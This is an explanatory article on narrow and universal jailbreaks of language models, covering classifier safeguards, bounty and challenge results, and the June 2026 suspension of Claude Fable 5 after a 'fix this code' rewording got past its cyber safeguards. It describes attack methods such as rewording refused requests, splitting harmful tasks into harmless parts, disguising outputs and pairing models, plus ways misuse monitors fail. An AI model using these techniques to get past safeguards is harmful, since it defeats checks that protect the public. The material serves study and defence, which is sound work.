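# Narrow, task-specific jailbreaks and how AI providers respond to them

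## What is a narrow jailbreak?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have some abilities that their developers do not want available to everyone, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent or writing code that breaks into a network. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are any measures that limit misuse of a model. A jailbreak, which some authors call a "bypass", is a way of prompting a model to do something its safeguards should have blocked.

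In the basic case, a model refuses a user's open request, then complies when the user rewords the same request or adds text around it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a block of text that early ChatGPT users attached to their questions. The model refused a harmful question sent alone but answered it with the text attached. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures this difference. Testers send a hazardous request in plain form, record the answer, then alter the request with an attack technique and measure how much worse the model behaves. A model that answers the plain request also has a safety problem, but it has not been jailbroken.

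The altered request can look ordinary. Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, went offline in June 2026 after US officials learned of a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the technique as essentially a request to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it, which is something programmers ask for every day.

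A narrow (or non-universal) jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour or a few, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour. DAN was universal because it worked with almost any question, whether about hacking, weapons or sexual content. The Fable 5 technique is near the narrow end of the scale. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a narrow jailbreak as one that depends on the details of a particular question or context and stops working when those change.

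Some narrow jailbreaks are also minor, meaning that they unlock only behaviour that is unlikely to do harm and that the developer blocks as a precaution. The term comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5's safeguards block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak gets the model to answer those requests but not dangerous ones. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June 2026 as minor. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, and four days earlier CNAS had described the severity of the June finding as still contested.

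### The layers of safeguards

Anthropic's July 2026 account of Fable 5 names four kinds of safeguard. Safety training changes the model itself so that it declines dangerous requests. Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that run beside the model, check requests and outputs, and block those they classify as dangerous. Monitoring looks for signs of abuse in past use, and Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose. Access rules determine who may use a model or a version of it with fewer restrictions.

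None of these safeguards is reliable alone, and developers do not expect any of them to be. Developers combine several as complementary layers, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) compare these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where the holes in one slice ideally lie over solid parts of the next.

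As of November 2026, Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes the differences. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, whose classifiers block high-risk cybersecurity work and most biology research. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Organisations must apply through a verification programme to use Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic says this did not weaken the safeguards.

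A jailbreak usually gets past some of these layers but not others. If someone finds wording that evades a classifier, monitoring may still detect them a day later.

### How broad is "universal"?

No standard threshold separates narrow jailbreaks from universal ones. Sharma and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works reliably, works on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain", and produces detailed and specific harmful information. CNAS counts a technique as universal if the same added text works across many requests, possibly in unrelated domains. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, requires a success rate above 75% in at least one domain. A technique that got answers to 80% of biology questions and to nothing else would be universal under FAR.AI's definition but would fail a rule that required an answer to every question.

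Anthropic used this kind of rule in 2025. It gave testers ten forbidden questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a single technique had to get detailed answers to all ten. The rule is hard to fudge, but it discards a lot of information, since a technique that gets answers to nine questions fails just like one that gets none.

Anthropic's 2026 redeployment post sorts jailbreaks into three categories instead. A minor jailbreak stays inside the safety margin or sometimes strays into ambiguous territory. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets some specific, clearly dangerous behaviour out of the model. A universal jailbreak opens up a whole class of such behaviour. The newer scheme therefore classifies jailbreaks by both how much they unlock and how harmful that material is. The 2025 rule could distinguish them only by how much they unlocked, because every question on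 its list was already forbidden. The newer scheme does not specify how many behaviours make up a "class", so two assessors could reasonably disagree about a technique that unlocks five.

Later proposals explicitly rate breadth on a scale. CNAS suggests one that goes from a single prompt, to many prompts in one domain, to many prompts across several domains. The Frontier Model Forum's draft rating framework of November 2026 has a similar scale. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a technique scores zero if it works on one specific action or target and cannot be adapted, and three if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack.

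### The 2025 tests

The ten-question rule came from the first large trial of Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic uses this name for safety classifiers trained on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In the trial, one classifier read the user's input, and another read the model's output as it was being written and could stop it midway.

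Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, 183 of whom they count as active, to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to report flaws. Over two months, these people spent more than 3,000 hours on it (central estimate 4,720), with up to $15,000 on offer for a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer everything. An automated grader compared each answer with what a model without safeguards would have given, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high.

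The trial found many narrow jailbreaks but no universal one, since none of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six questions at half detail. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, while more than thirty succeeded on the easiest.

Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it looked nearly innocent, and others drew out answers so long that they collected points through length. When the researchers required about as much detail as a model without safeguards gives, no report succeeded on more than five questions.

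The prototype was also harder to jailbreak because it refused so many requests, including roughly 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The best-known figure from this work comes from a later, more usable version, which people did not attack in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, researchers tried 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate was 86% with safety training alone and 4.4% with the improved classifiers. The classifiers required 23.7% more computation and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

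From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to jailbreak a guarded model. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat messages and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four teams did in the last two, and Anthropic paid them a total of $55,000.

Of the four participants who passed all eight levels of Anthropic's jailbreak challenge, one had a universal jailbreak. Another's was borderline, because the participant had to rework it for some questions and feed in parts of the answer for the last. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* records that the other two used several separate jailbreaks, none of them universal. One participant had cleared the last level this way by 9 February, when The Decoder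 (2025) reported this and said a universal jailbreak was still missing.

Anthropic pointed out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from a grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could have repaired them as attacks came in. The second difference matters a good deal for anyone collecting narrow jailbreaks, because they must all keep working long enough to be used.

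### How narrow jailbreaks add up

There is a simple way to measure the effect. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a figure called union coverage:

UC = |⋃ S(v)| / |P|

Here P is the full set of test prompts, S(v) is the set of prompts on which variant v of an attack succeeds, and the union is over all the variants tried. If one variant gets answers to questions 1 to 4 of an eight-question test and another gets answers to questions 5 to 8, each has a success rate of 50%, but together they cover 100%. When union coverage is well above the best single rate, the variants succeed on different prompts, and reporting only the best rate understates what an attacker who tries many variants can reach.

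Whether narrow jailbreaks complement each other in this way has to be checked case by case. They barely did in the 2025 bounty. When Sharma and colleagues pooled each participant's reports, the best total at the stricter standard of detail was six questions out of ten, compared with five for the best single report. In the public challenge, which used a different system and eight questions, pooling was enough to win.

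### What the next generation changed

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two families of attack that the 2025 design missed. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and has the model reassemble them. In the other, the model disguises its answer so that a classifier checking only the output does not flag it. Both work because the 2025 design checked questions and answers separately.

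These attacks reduce the model's performance, so a jailbroken model may answer a question but answer it badly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such technique and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues note that the gap between the two techniques suggests attackers could find others that reduce performance less.

The main repair was an "exchange classifier", which checks each answer together with the question that produced it. This took about 50% more computation than the 2025 design, so the team added a first stage that needs less computation, screens every exchange, and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity while the model writes and adds almost no computation.

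The team paid testers to attack each design with eight forbidden questions. A technique counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, and as universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

| Design | Testers' queries | High-risk techniques found | Per 1,000 queries | Answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
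| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage screening | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Two-stage screening with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

The clearest gain is the reduction in computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation for the final system at about 1%, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic. The gain in robustness is likely real but rests on small counts. At the rate for two-stage screening without the probe, 198,000 queries would be expected to yield between one and two high-risk techniques, so finding one is weak evidence of a difference between the last two rows. Despite the zero in the third row, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty programme did find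 universal jailbreaks of that system, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

When testers report no universal jailbreak, the result shows only that they had not found one with their methods by that date. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to CNAS. FAR.AI found none in its tests of the successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports one that drew help with cyberattacks from the same model.

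### Why developers defended against universal jailbreaks first

The original argument, made by Sharma and colleagues, concerns a non-expert who wants to carry out a long and difficult scientific process, such as making a chemical weapon. They argue that this person needs a universal jailbreak for three reasons. The answers must be reliable, because a novice cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. The jailbreak must work on most questions in the field, because the process has many steps. It must also produce specific instructions, because a general account would leave the novice stuck.

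The paper supports the second reason with a rough model of a process with N steps. At each step, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, a figure taken from the most successful tester, and otherwise gets only partial information. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is 0.6 to the power N, or about 0.6% for ten steps. An attacker with a true universal jailbreak would get detailed answers at all ten. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, and the paper offers the model only as an illustration, but it helps explain why blocking most answers can be nearly as good as blocking all of them.

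A technique that works everywhere can be reused with little adaptation, which is why the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks such "master keys" as a stronger threat than jailbreaks tied to one request.

Anthropic set its priorities using this reasoning. In its May 2025 report on the stricter protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, it said its deployment safeguards focus on universal jailbreaks and on blocking a narrow class of harmful information. It offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak through its standing bounty for biological threats, and does not seek narrow ones there. By the time of Fable 5, Anthropic had made the aim explicit. In its June 2026 statement, it accepted that every safeguard in the industry is open to non-universal jailbreaks, and described a strategy of making jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce.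 Under this strategy, narrow jailbreaks are expected to keep appearing, and monitoring has to deal with them.

However, the argument weakens as the number of steps falls. With N = 1, the same formula gives the attacker a 60% chance of success. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, but in cybersecurity a single answer can matter a great deal, particularly to an expert who can supply the rest. AI Frontiers argues more generally that more limited jailbreaks are still dangerous when they target high-risk domains. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale of July 2026, a technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero for breadth, but assessors may still raise its overall rating if that vulnerability is new, critical, hard to discover and present in widely used software.

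## Why can a request that looks harmless get past a safeguard?

A safety classifier can assess only text, but whether an answer does harm often depends on who receives it and what that person does next, and the text may not reveal either. For example, an intruder who wants to break into a system can send the same file of code, with the same request to look for weak points, as a security engineer who plans to repair them.

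Whether someone asks a model to fix flaws or to search for them does not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to spot weaknesses. The repair itself can also reveal the flaw. In its July 2026 account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit (code that abuses a flaw) after reading a public report of the flaw or seeing the patch for it.

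Abilities that serve both legitimate and harmful purposes are usually called "dual use", and they exist in other fields besides cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from medicine. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic adds that sophisticated actors know how to present dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

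Developers could resolve many of these cases if they knew who the user was, which is one reason they have access rules such as the verification programme for Mythos 5.2. On a service open to anyone, the classifier has only the text, where a user can claim to have permission but can't prove it.

### Where finding and fixing flaws falls

Anthropic trains Fable 5's cyber classifiers to sort requests into four categories.

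| Category | Two examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits; finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
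| Benign use | Debugging; fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities | Allow, with some false positives |

Even the prohibited category includes some dual-use techniques, such as evading antivirus software. Defenders regularly practise them, but Anthropic bans them because they help attackers far more than defenders. The high-risk dual-use category covers much of security professionals' daily work. Anthropic writes that context separates legitimate work from harmful work: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A classifier cannot answer that question from a prompt, so Fable 5 blocks the professionals too.

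Requests to find or fix flaws fall into three of the four categories. Repairing a known flaw is benign, finding an easy one is low-risk, and finding one that other models would miss is high-risk. The wording of the request may be the same whether the flaw is easy or hard to find, because the difficulty depends on the code and on what rival models can do. Someone who asks a model to check a file may not know what is in it. A classifier that also reads the answer is more likely to tell the two cases apart, but it would still need information about what other models can find, which changes whenever a competitor releases a stronger one.

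Anthropic could avoid this difficulty by blocking all searches for vulnerabilities. It does not want to, because it shares the security community's long-standing view that defenders gain more than attackers when people find flaws and disclose them responsibly. Instead, it tries to stop Fable 5 from automatically generating exploits and from finding very complex vulnerabilities that usually only top experts can identify.

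### The safety margin

A developer that cannot tell exactly where harm begins can block requests a little before that point. Requests can be pictured on a line from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. The classifier estimates where each request belongs and blocks any it places beyond a boundary the developer sets.

The estimates are sometimes wrong, so if the boundary sits exactly where harm begins, some harmful requests will land just to the left of it and get through. The developer therefore moves the boundary further left, which creates a safety margin, a band of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier also blocks. Anthropic wanted to make Fable 5's other abilities widely available, so it made the margin much larger than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

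The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A disguised request looks less harmful to the classifier than it is. A slight disguise is enough only for requests that were already near the boundary, and with a wide margin those are probably harmless anyway. A dangerous request is much further from the boundary, so it needs a far better disguise.

The wider a developer's safety margin, the more harmless material it blocks, and the more opportunities there are to "jailbreak" the model into doing something harmless. A simple count of reported jailbreaks could therefore make a cautious developer look worse than a careless one.

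An example with invented numbers illustrates the downside of the margin. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. At the looser setting, the classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. At the stricter setting, it catches 99% and wrongly blocks 5%.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 950 | 990 | +40 |
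| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 10 | −40 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 49,950 | +39,960 |
| Harmful share of all blocked requests | 8.7% | 1.9% | −6.8 points |

The stricter setting cuts the number of missed harmful requests by 80%, but it also blocks 999 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it catches. The change is worth making only if letting one harmful request through does more harm than wrongly blocking 999 harmless ones. That is easy to believe if the harmful request concerns a biological weapon, but much harder if it concerns a flaw that any scanner would find.

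The ratio also depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. If only 100 of the million requests were harmful, the same change of setting would catch 4 more of them and block 39,996 more harmless ones, or 9,999 for each extra harmful request caught. However, a false positive on Fable 5 inconveniences the user less than a flat refusal would, because a weaker model answers instead.

This trade-off holds for a given classifier, but a developer can also train a better one that separates harmless from harmful requests more clearly and so needs less margin. Anthropic did this for biology after launching Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked a range of experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the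 weaker model in its tests. It also reported that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful content and dual-use research, but gave no figure for this. Users can now ask Fable 5 about their lab results, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Anthropic does not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology.

### How harmless parts add up to a harmful whole

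A safety margin helps when a request is more dangerous than it looks, but it helps much less when each request is harmless and the danger comes from combining the answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) describes a real case in which people used language models at each step of applying for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for things like cover letters and answers to interview questions, as any applicant might, so blocking those requests would have blocked ordinary job seekers too.

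Researchers described this problem formally in 2024. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, distinguish an attacker who forces a model to produce a forbidden answer from one who works out the forbidden answer from permitted ones. A test that checks each answer for forbidden content will detect only the former. They proposed measuring what the attacker learns:

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

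Here p₀ and p₁ are the attacker's confidence in the correct forbidden answer before and after the conversation. If the conversation taught the attacker nothing, p₁ equals p₀ and the leakage is zero. The formula includes the first factor because a large relative gain may still leave the attacker ignorant. Rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the formula gives the first a hundred times as much weight.

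Glukhov and colleagues then proved that any defence that guarantees a limit on expected leakage must lose some usefulness. One defence they analyse returns blank replies at random, more often when an answer could reveal more in the worst case. Honest users who need the same facts as an attacker get blank replies too. The proof does not establish how large the loss must be in practice, and a provider may be content to make misuse harder without guaranteeing a limit on leakage.

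A harmful task can be split between models from different companies. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weak model that often complied but did the work badly. Together, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B wrote working code with a deliberate security flaw in 43% of cases, while neither got much above 3% alone. The gain varied a lot between pairs. Mistral 7B, another weak model, succeeded about 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude's help. The tasks were synthetic and GPT-4 graded the results, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

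Nobody jailbroke the capable model in this experiment, and it never produced anything harmful. Its developer could have read every message it received and found nothing to block, because the harmful step took place on another model.

### Monitoring the whole sequence

If all the parts of a harmful task pass through one provider, the provider can look at them together. Checking them separately works poorly. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) report that classifiers labelled about 97% of the separate parts as harmless. They also report that six of the seven AI agents they tested refused 88–96% of the whole tasks but only about 5.5–17% of the same tasks when split into parts.

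Brown and colleagues measured how much a user's history helps in detecting misuse. They scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On single messages, an off-the-shelf classifier scored 0.60 for parts of harmful tasks and 0.71 for conventional jailbreak prompts. Training it on examples of the exact attacks, which favours the defender, raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89, but the parts remained harder to detect.

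They then built a detector that assesses users instead of individual messages. It scores every message a user has sent, keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious, and passes these together to a language model that decides whether they form a pattern. With a large model as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the small trained classifier, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the method seems to need a model that can reason about how the messages fit together.

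Keeping the most suspicious messages worked better than keeping the most recent ones, because a user who sends many harmless messages soon pushes the suspicious ones out of a short record. Harmless traffic mixed in still raised the false-positive rate considerably. The method also assumes that the provider can link all of a person's messages to one account, which fails if the person has several accounts or uses several providers.

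*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on transcripts of agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email and databases. Each monitor was allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. A monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful tasks that users had split into parts, while one that read the whole history caught 96%.

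The figure of 78% looks surprisingly good beside Brown and colleagues' near-chance result for single messages, but Brown and colleagues classified users' questions, while Pramod and colleagues' monitor rated an agent's actions. Sending a deceptive email is recognisably harmful, even if each instruction leading up to it looked innocent. This suggests that harm is easier to detect in actions than in requests, although the tests differ in too many other ways to show this directly.

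A 10% false-positive rate is very high for a system that blocks people. If the invented service above handled a million conversations instead of a million requests, a monitor with that rate would flag 99,900 harmless conversations while catching about 960 harmful ones. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. A monitor with a 10% rate could help choose which conversations to examine more closely, but few providers could use it to block people.

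Monitors can also flag a task at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completed the user's goal. The monitor that caught 96% of harmful tasks flagged only 17% of them at the right time. Monitors that focused on the agent's actions did better, at 33–50%. Most of the badly timed flags were early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag still stops the attack, so a developer worried only about catastrophe might not mind. But at that stage there is little evidence, and the monitor would interrupt a user who had not yet done anything wrong.

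The monitors also flagged harmful-sounding conversations in which nothing harmful happened. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, most of the action-focused monitors still flagged 28–48% of the conversations. One language model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools, and nobody in the main tests was trying to evade the monitors. Pramod and colleagues therefore treat good scores on their benchmark as a sign that a monitor catches unintentional violations, not that it would withstand a determined attacker.

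### Is it a jailbreak if the work was harmless?

Fable 5 refused requests to review code for security problems but complied with requests to fix it. Katie Moussouris, who founded a company that helps organisations handle reports of security flaws, was the only outside expert known to have read the research at the time. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she denied that the researchers had found a jailbreak: "That is not a guardrail bypass." In her view, they had watched a model find, fix and test flaws, as defenders do every day, and their prompts worked because the requests were defensive. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed because coding models are, he argued, meant to fix bugs, and security flaws are the most important ones.

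Anthropic called the finding a bypass, but it has made a similar argument in its own defence. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that shortly after Fable 5's launch, the company denied that a different claimed jailbreak was a real one. Whether or not it was right, a developer has an interest in a narrow definition, which is a reason to settle the definition before asking who benefits from it.

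The disagreement is over what a safeguard is "meant to block." The phrase could refer to the rule the developer set. The developer intended Fable 5 to block some security reviews of code, and the researchers got past that rule by obtaining much the same work by other means. The phrase could also refer to the rule's purpose, which is to prevent cyberattacks. On that reading, a technique that yields only routine repair work hasn't bypassed anything that matters.

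The first reading is more useful for recording findings. If a model refuses a job under one description and accepts the same job under another, then under the developer's own policy either the refusal was a false positive or the acceptance was a gap. Both show the developer where its safeguards respond more to the wording than to the work. This reading applies only where the developer has a rule against the job. For example, Anthropic does not try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, so a prompt that does this does not break a rule.

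A harmless breach also matters because someone could send the same request with different code, perhaps containing a flaw that no other model can find, and Anthropic does want to block that. The code in the research contained flaws that were already public or that the researchers had planted. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could find the flaws in the report, so those results gave an attacker little. These findings are less informative about what the same wording would have produced with harder code.

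Moussouris's practical argument is harder to answer. She predicted that no one could properly fix this behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic later acknowledged that its retrained classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris took this as confirmation and added that most organisations that need the help will never qualify for Mythos. She was right that the change would make the model worse for defenders, though how much worse is unclear.

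Her argument is stronger against closing the gap than against recording it. A developer can log a breach, learn from it and decide that a repair would block too much legitimate work. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for this by giving its lowest rating, zero ("informational"), to a jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools. Assessors can raise the rating if the finding combines with other unrepaired ones to create a materially worse risk, but they would struggle to notice this if nobody had recorded the finding.

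## What happened when one bypass took Claude Fable 5 offline?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, the less guarded version of the same model, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public version.

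In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Testers from the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic itself spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic warned at launch that it probably could not make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Fable 5 was available to the public for three days before the government acted.

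### What the Amazon researchers reported

The bypass came from researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first Glasswing partners. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers were testing Fable 5 during its launch week. In mid-June, Kahn wrote that it was still unclear why Amazon had decided to test the model.

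Amazon's report was not public at the time. Anthropic shared it privately with Moussouris and described it, without reproducing it, in a fuller account on 30 June. Outsiders therefore know its contents mainly through Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the outcome, and through Moussouris, a reviewer Anthropic chose. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

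Moussouris described the method on Luta Security's site. The researchers gave the flawed code to three models, Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, and asked each to "review the code for security issues". She mentioned a refusal only from Fable 5, which complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code" instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

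Anthropic first said, on 12 June, that the technique had identified a small number of minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. That code may be one of the test scripts that Moussouris mentions, since one way to test a repair is to run an attack and see if it still works. The new detail matters because exploit development is among the high-risk work that Anthropic intends Fable 5 to block. Anthropic still classed the whole finding as routine defensive work, partly because every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

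Other descriptions made the bypass sound much more powerful. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, summarises public reporting that the method gave access to unrestricted abilities, such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes anything like this. Outsiders cannot be sure which account is right without seeing the report, but the only named people who have described its contents in detail support the milder one.

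### How the report reached the government

According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned his researchers' finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. Herrera and Nolan cite two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon for their account of the White House call.

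Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives a slightly different account, also from unnamed sources. In this account, Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night to share the report, and at least five other companies, which Axios does not name, called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) notes that Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing, so he was not an obvious person to receive a technical finding about an AI model. However, he had been leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because cyberattacks using it could endanger the financial system.

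David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with a jailbreak, but did not name the partner. Anthropic confirmed on 30 June that Amazon researchers had written the report and that the directive came after the government learned of it. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share the details. Only unnamed sources have described Jassy's calls, their timing and the involvement of other companies.

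In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, testified before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He said the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said the job belonged to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

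Jassy's call and Kessler's evaluation could both have played a part. The government might already have assessed the risks of Mythos and then acted when it heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Kessler's testimony does not show how much of the evaluation concerned the Amazon technique.

### Friday, 12 June

The government and Anthropic disagree about how the day began. The only exact time on the record comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

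| Time (Eastern) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early Friday | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 | Unnamed official, in Axios |
| 1pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Unnamed Anthropic source, in Axios |
| 5:21pm | Anthropic receives the written directive | Anthropic |
| By about 10pm | Anthropic takes the models offline | Herrera and Nolan |

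A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered the export of Fable a security threat. This is hard to reconcile with the official's account of hours of talks that morning, unless exports did not come up.

The accounts also differ on what the government demanded. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, either to fix the bypass or to withdraw the model. Axios' Anthropic source remembered an order to take both models down, with no details of the threat. The difference may have had little practical effect. Anthropic did not announce a classifier that blocks the technique until 18 days later, and probably no one could have trained and tested one in 90 minutes.

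### The directive

The directive, a letter to Amodei from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreign users in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not apply to Americans, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

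The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted, but two news agencies saw copies. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that he acted because officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Both reports can be correct if Lutnick named a general danger without supporting facts. Anthropic likewise said the letter contained no specific details of the concern. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, and the company had to infer that the Amazon report was the basis for the order.

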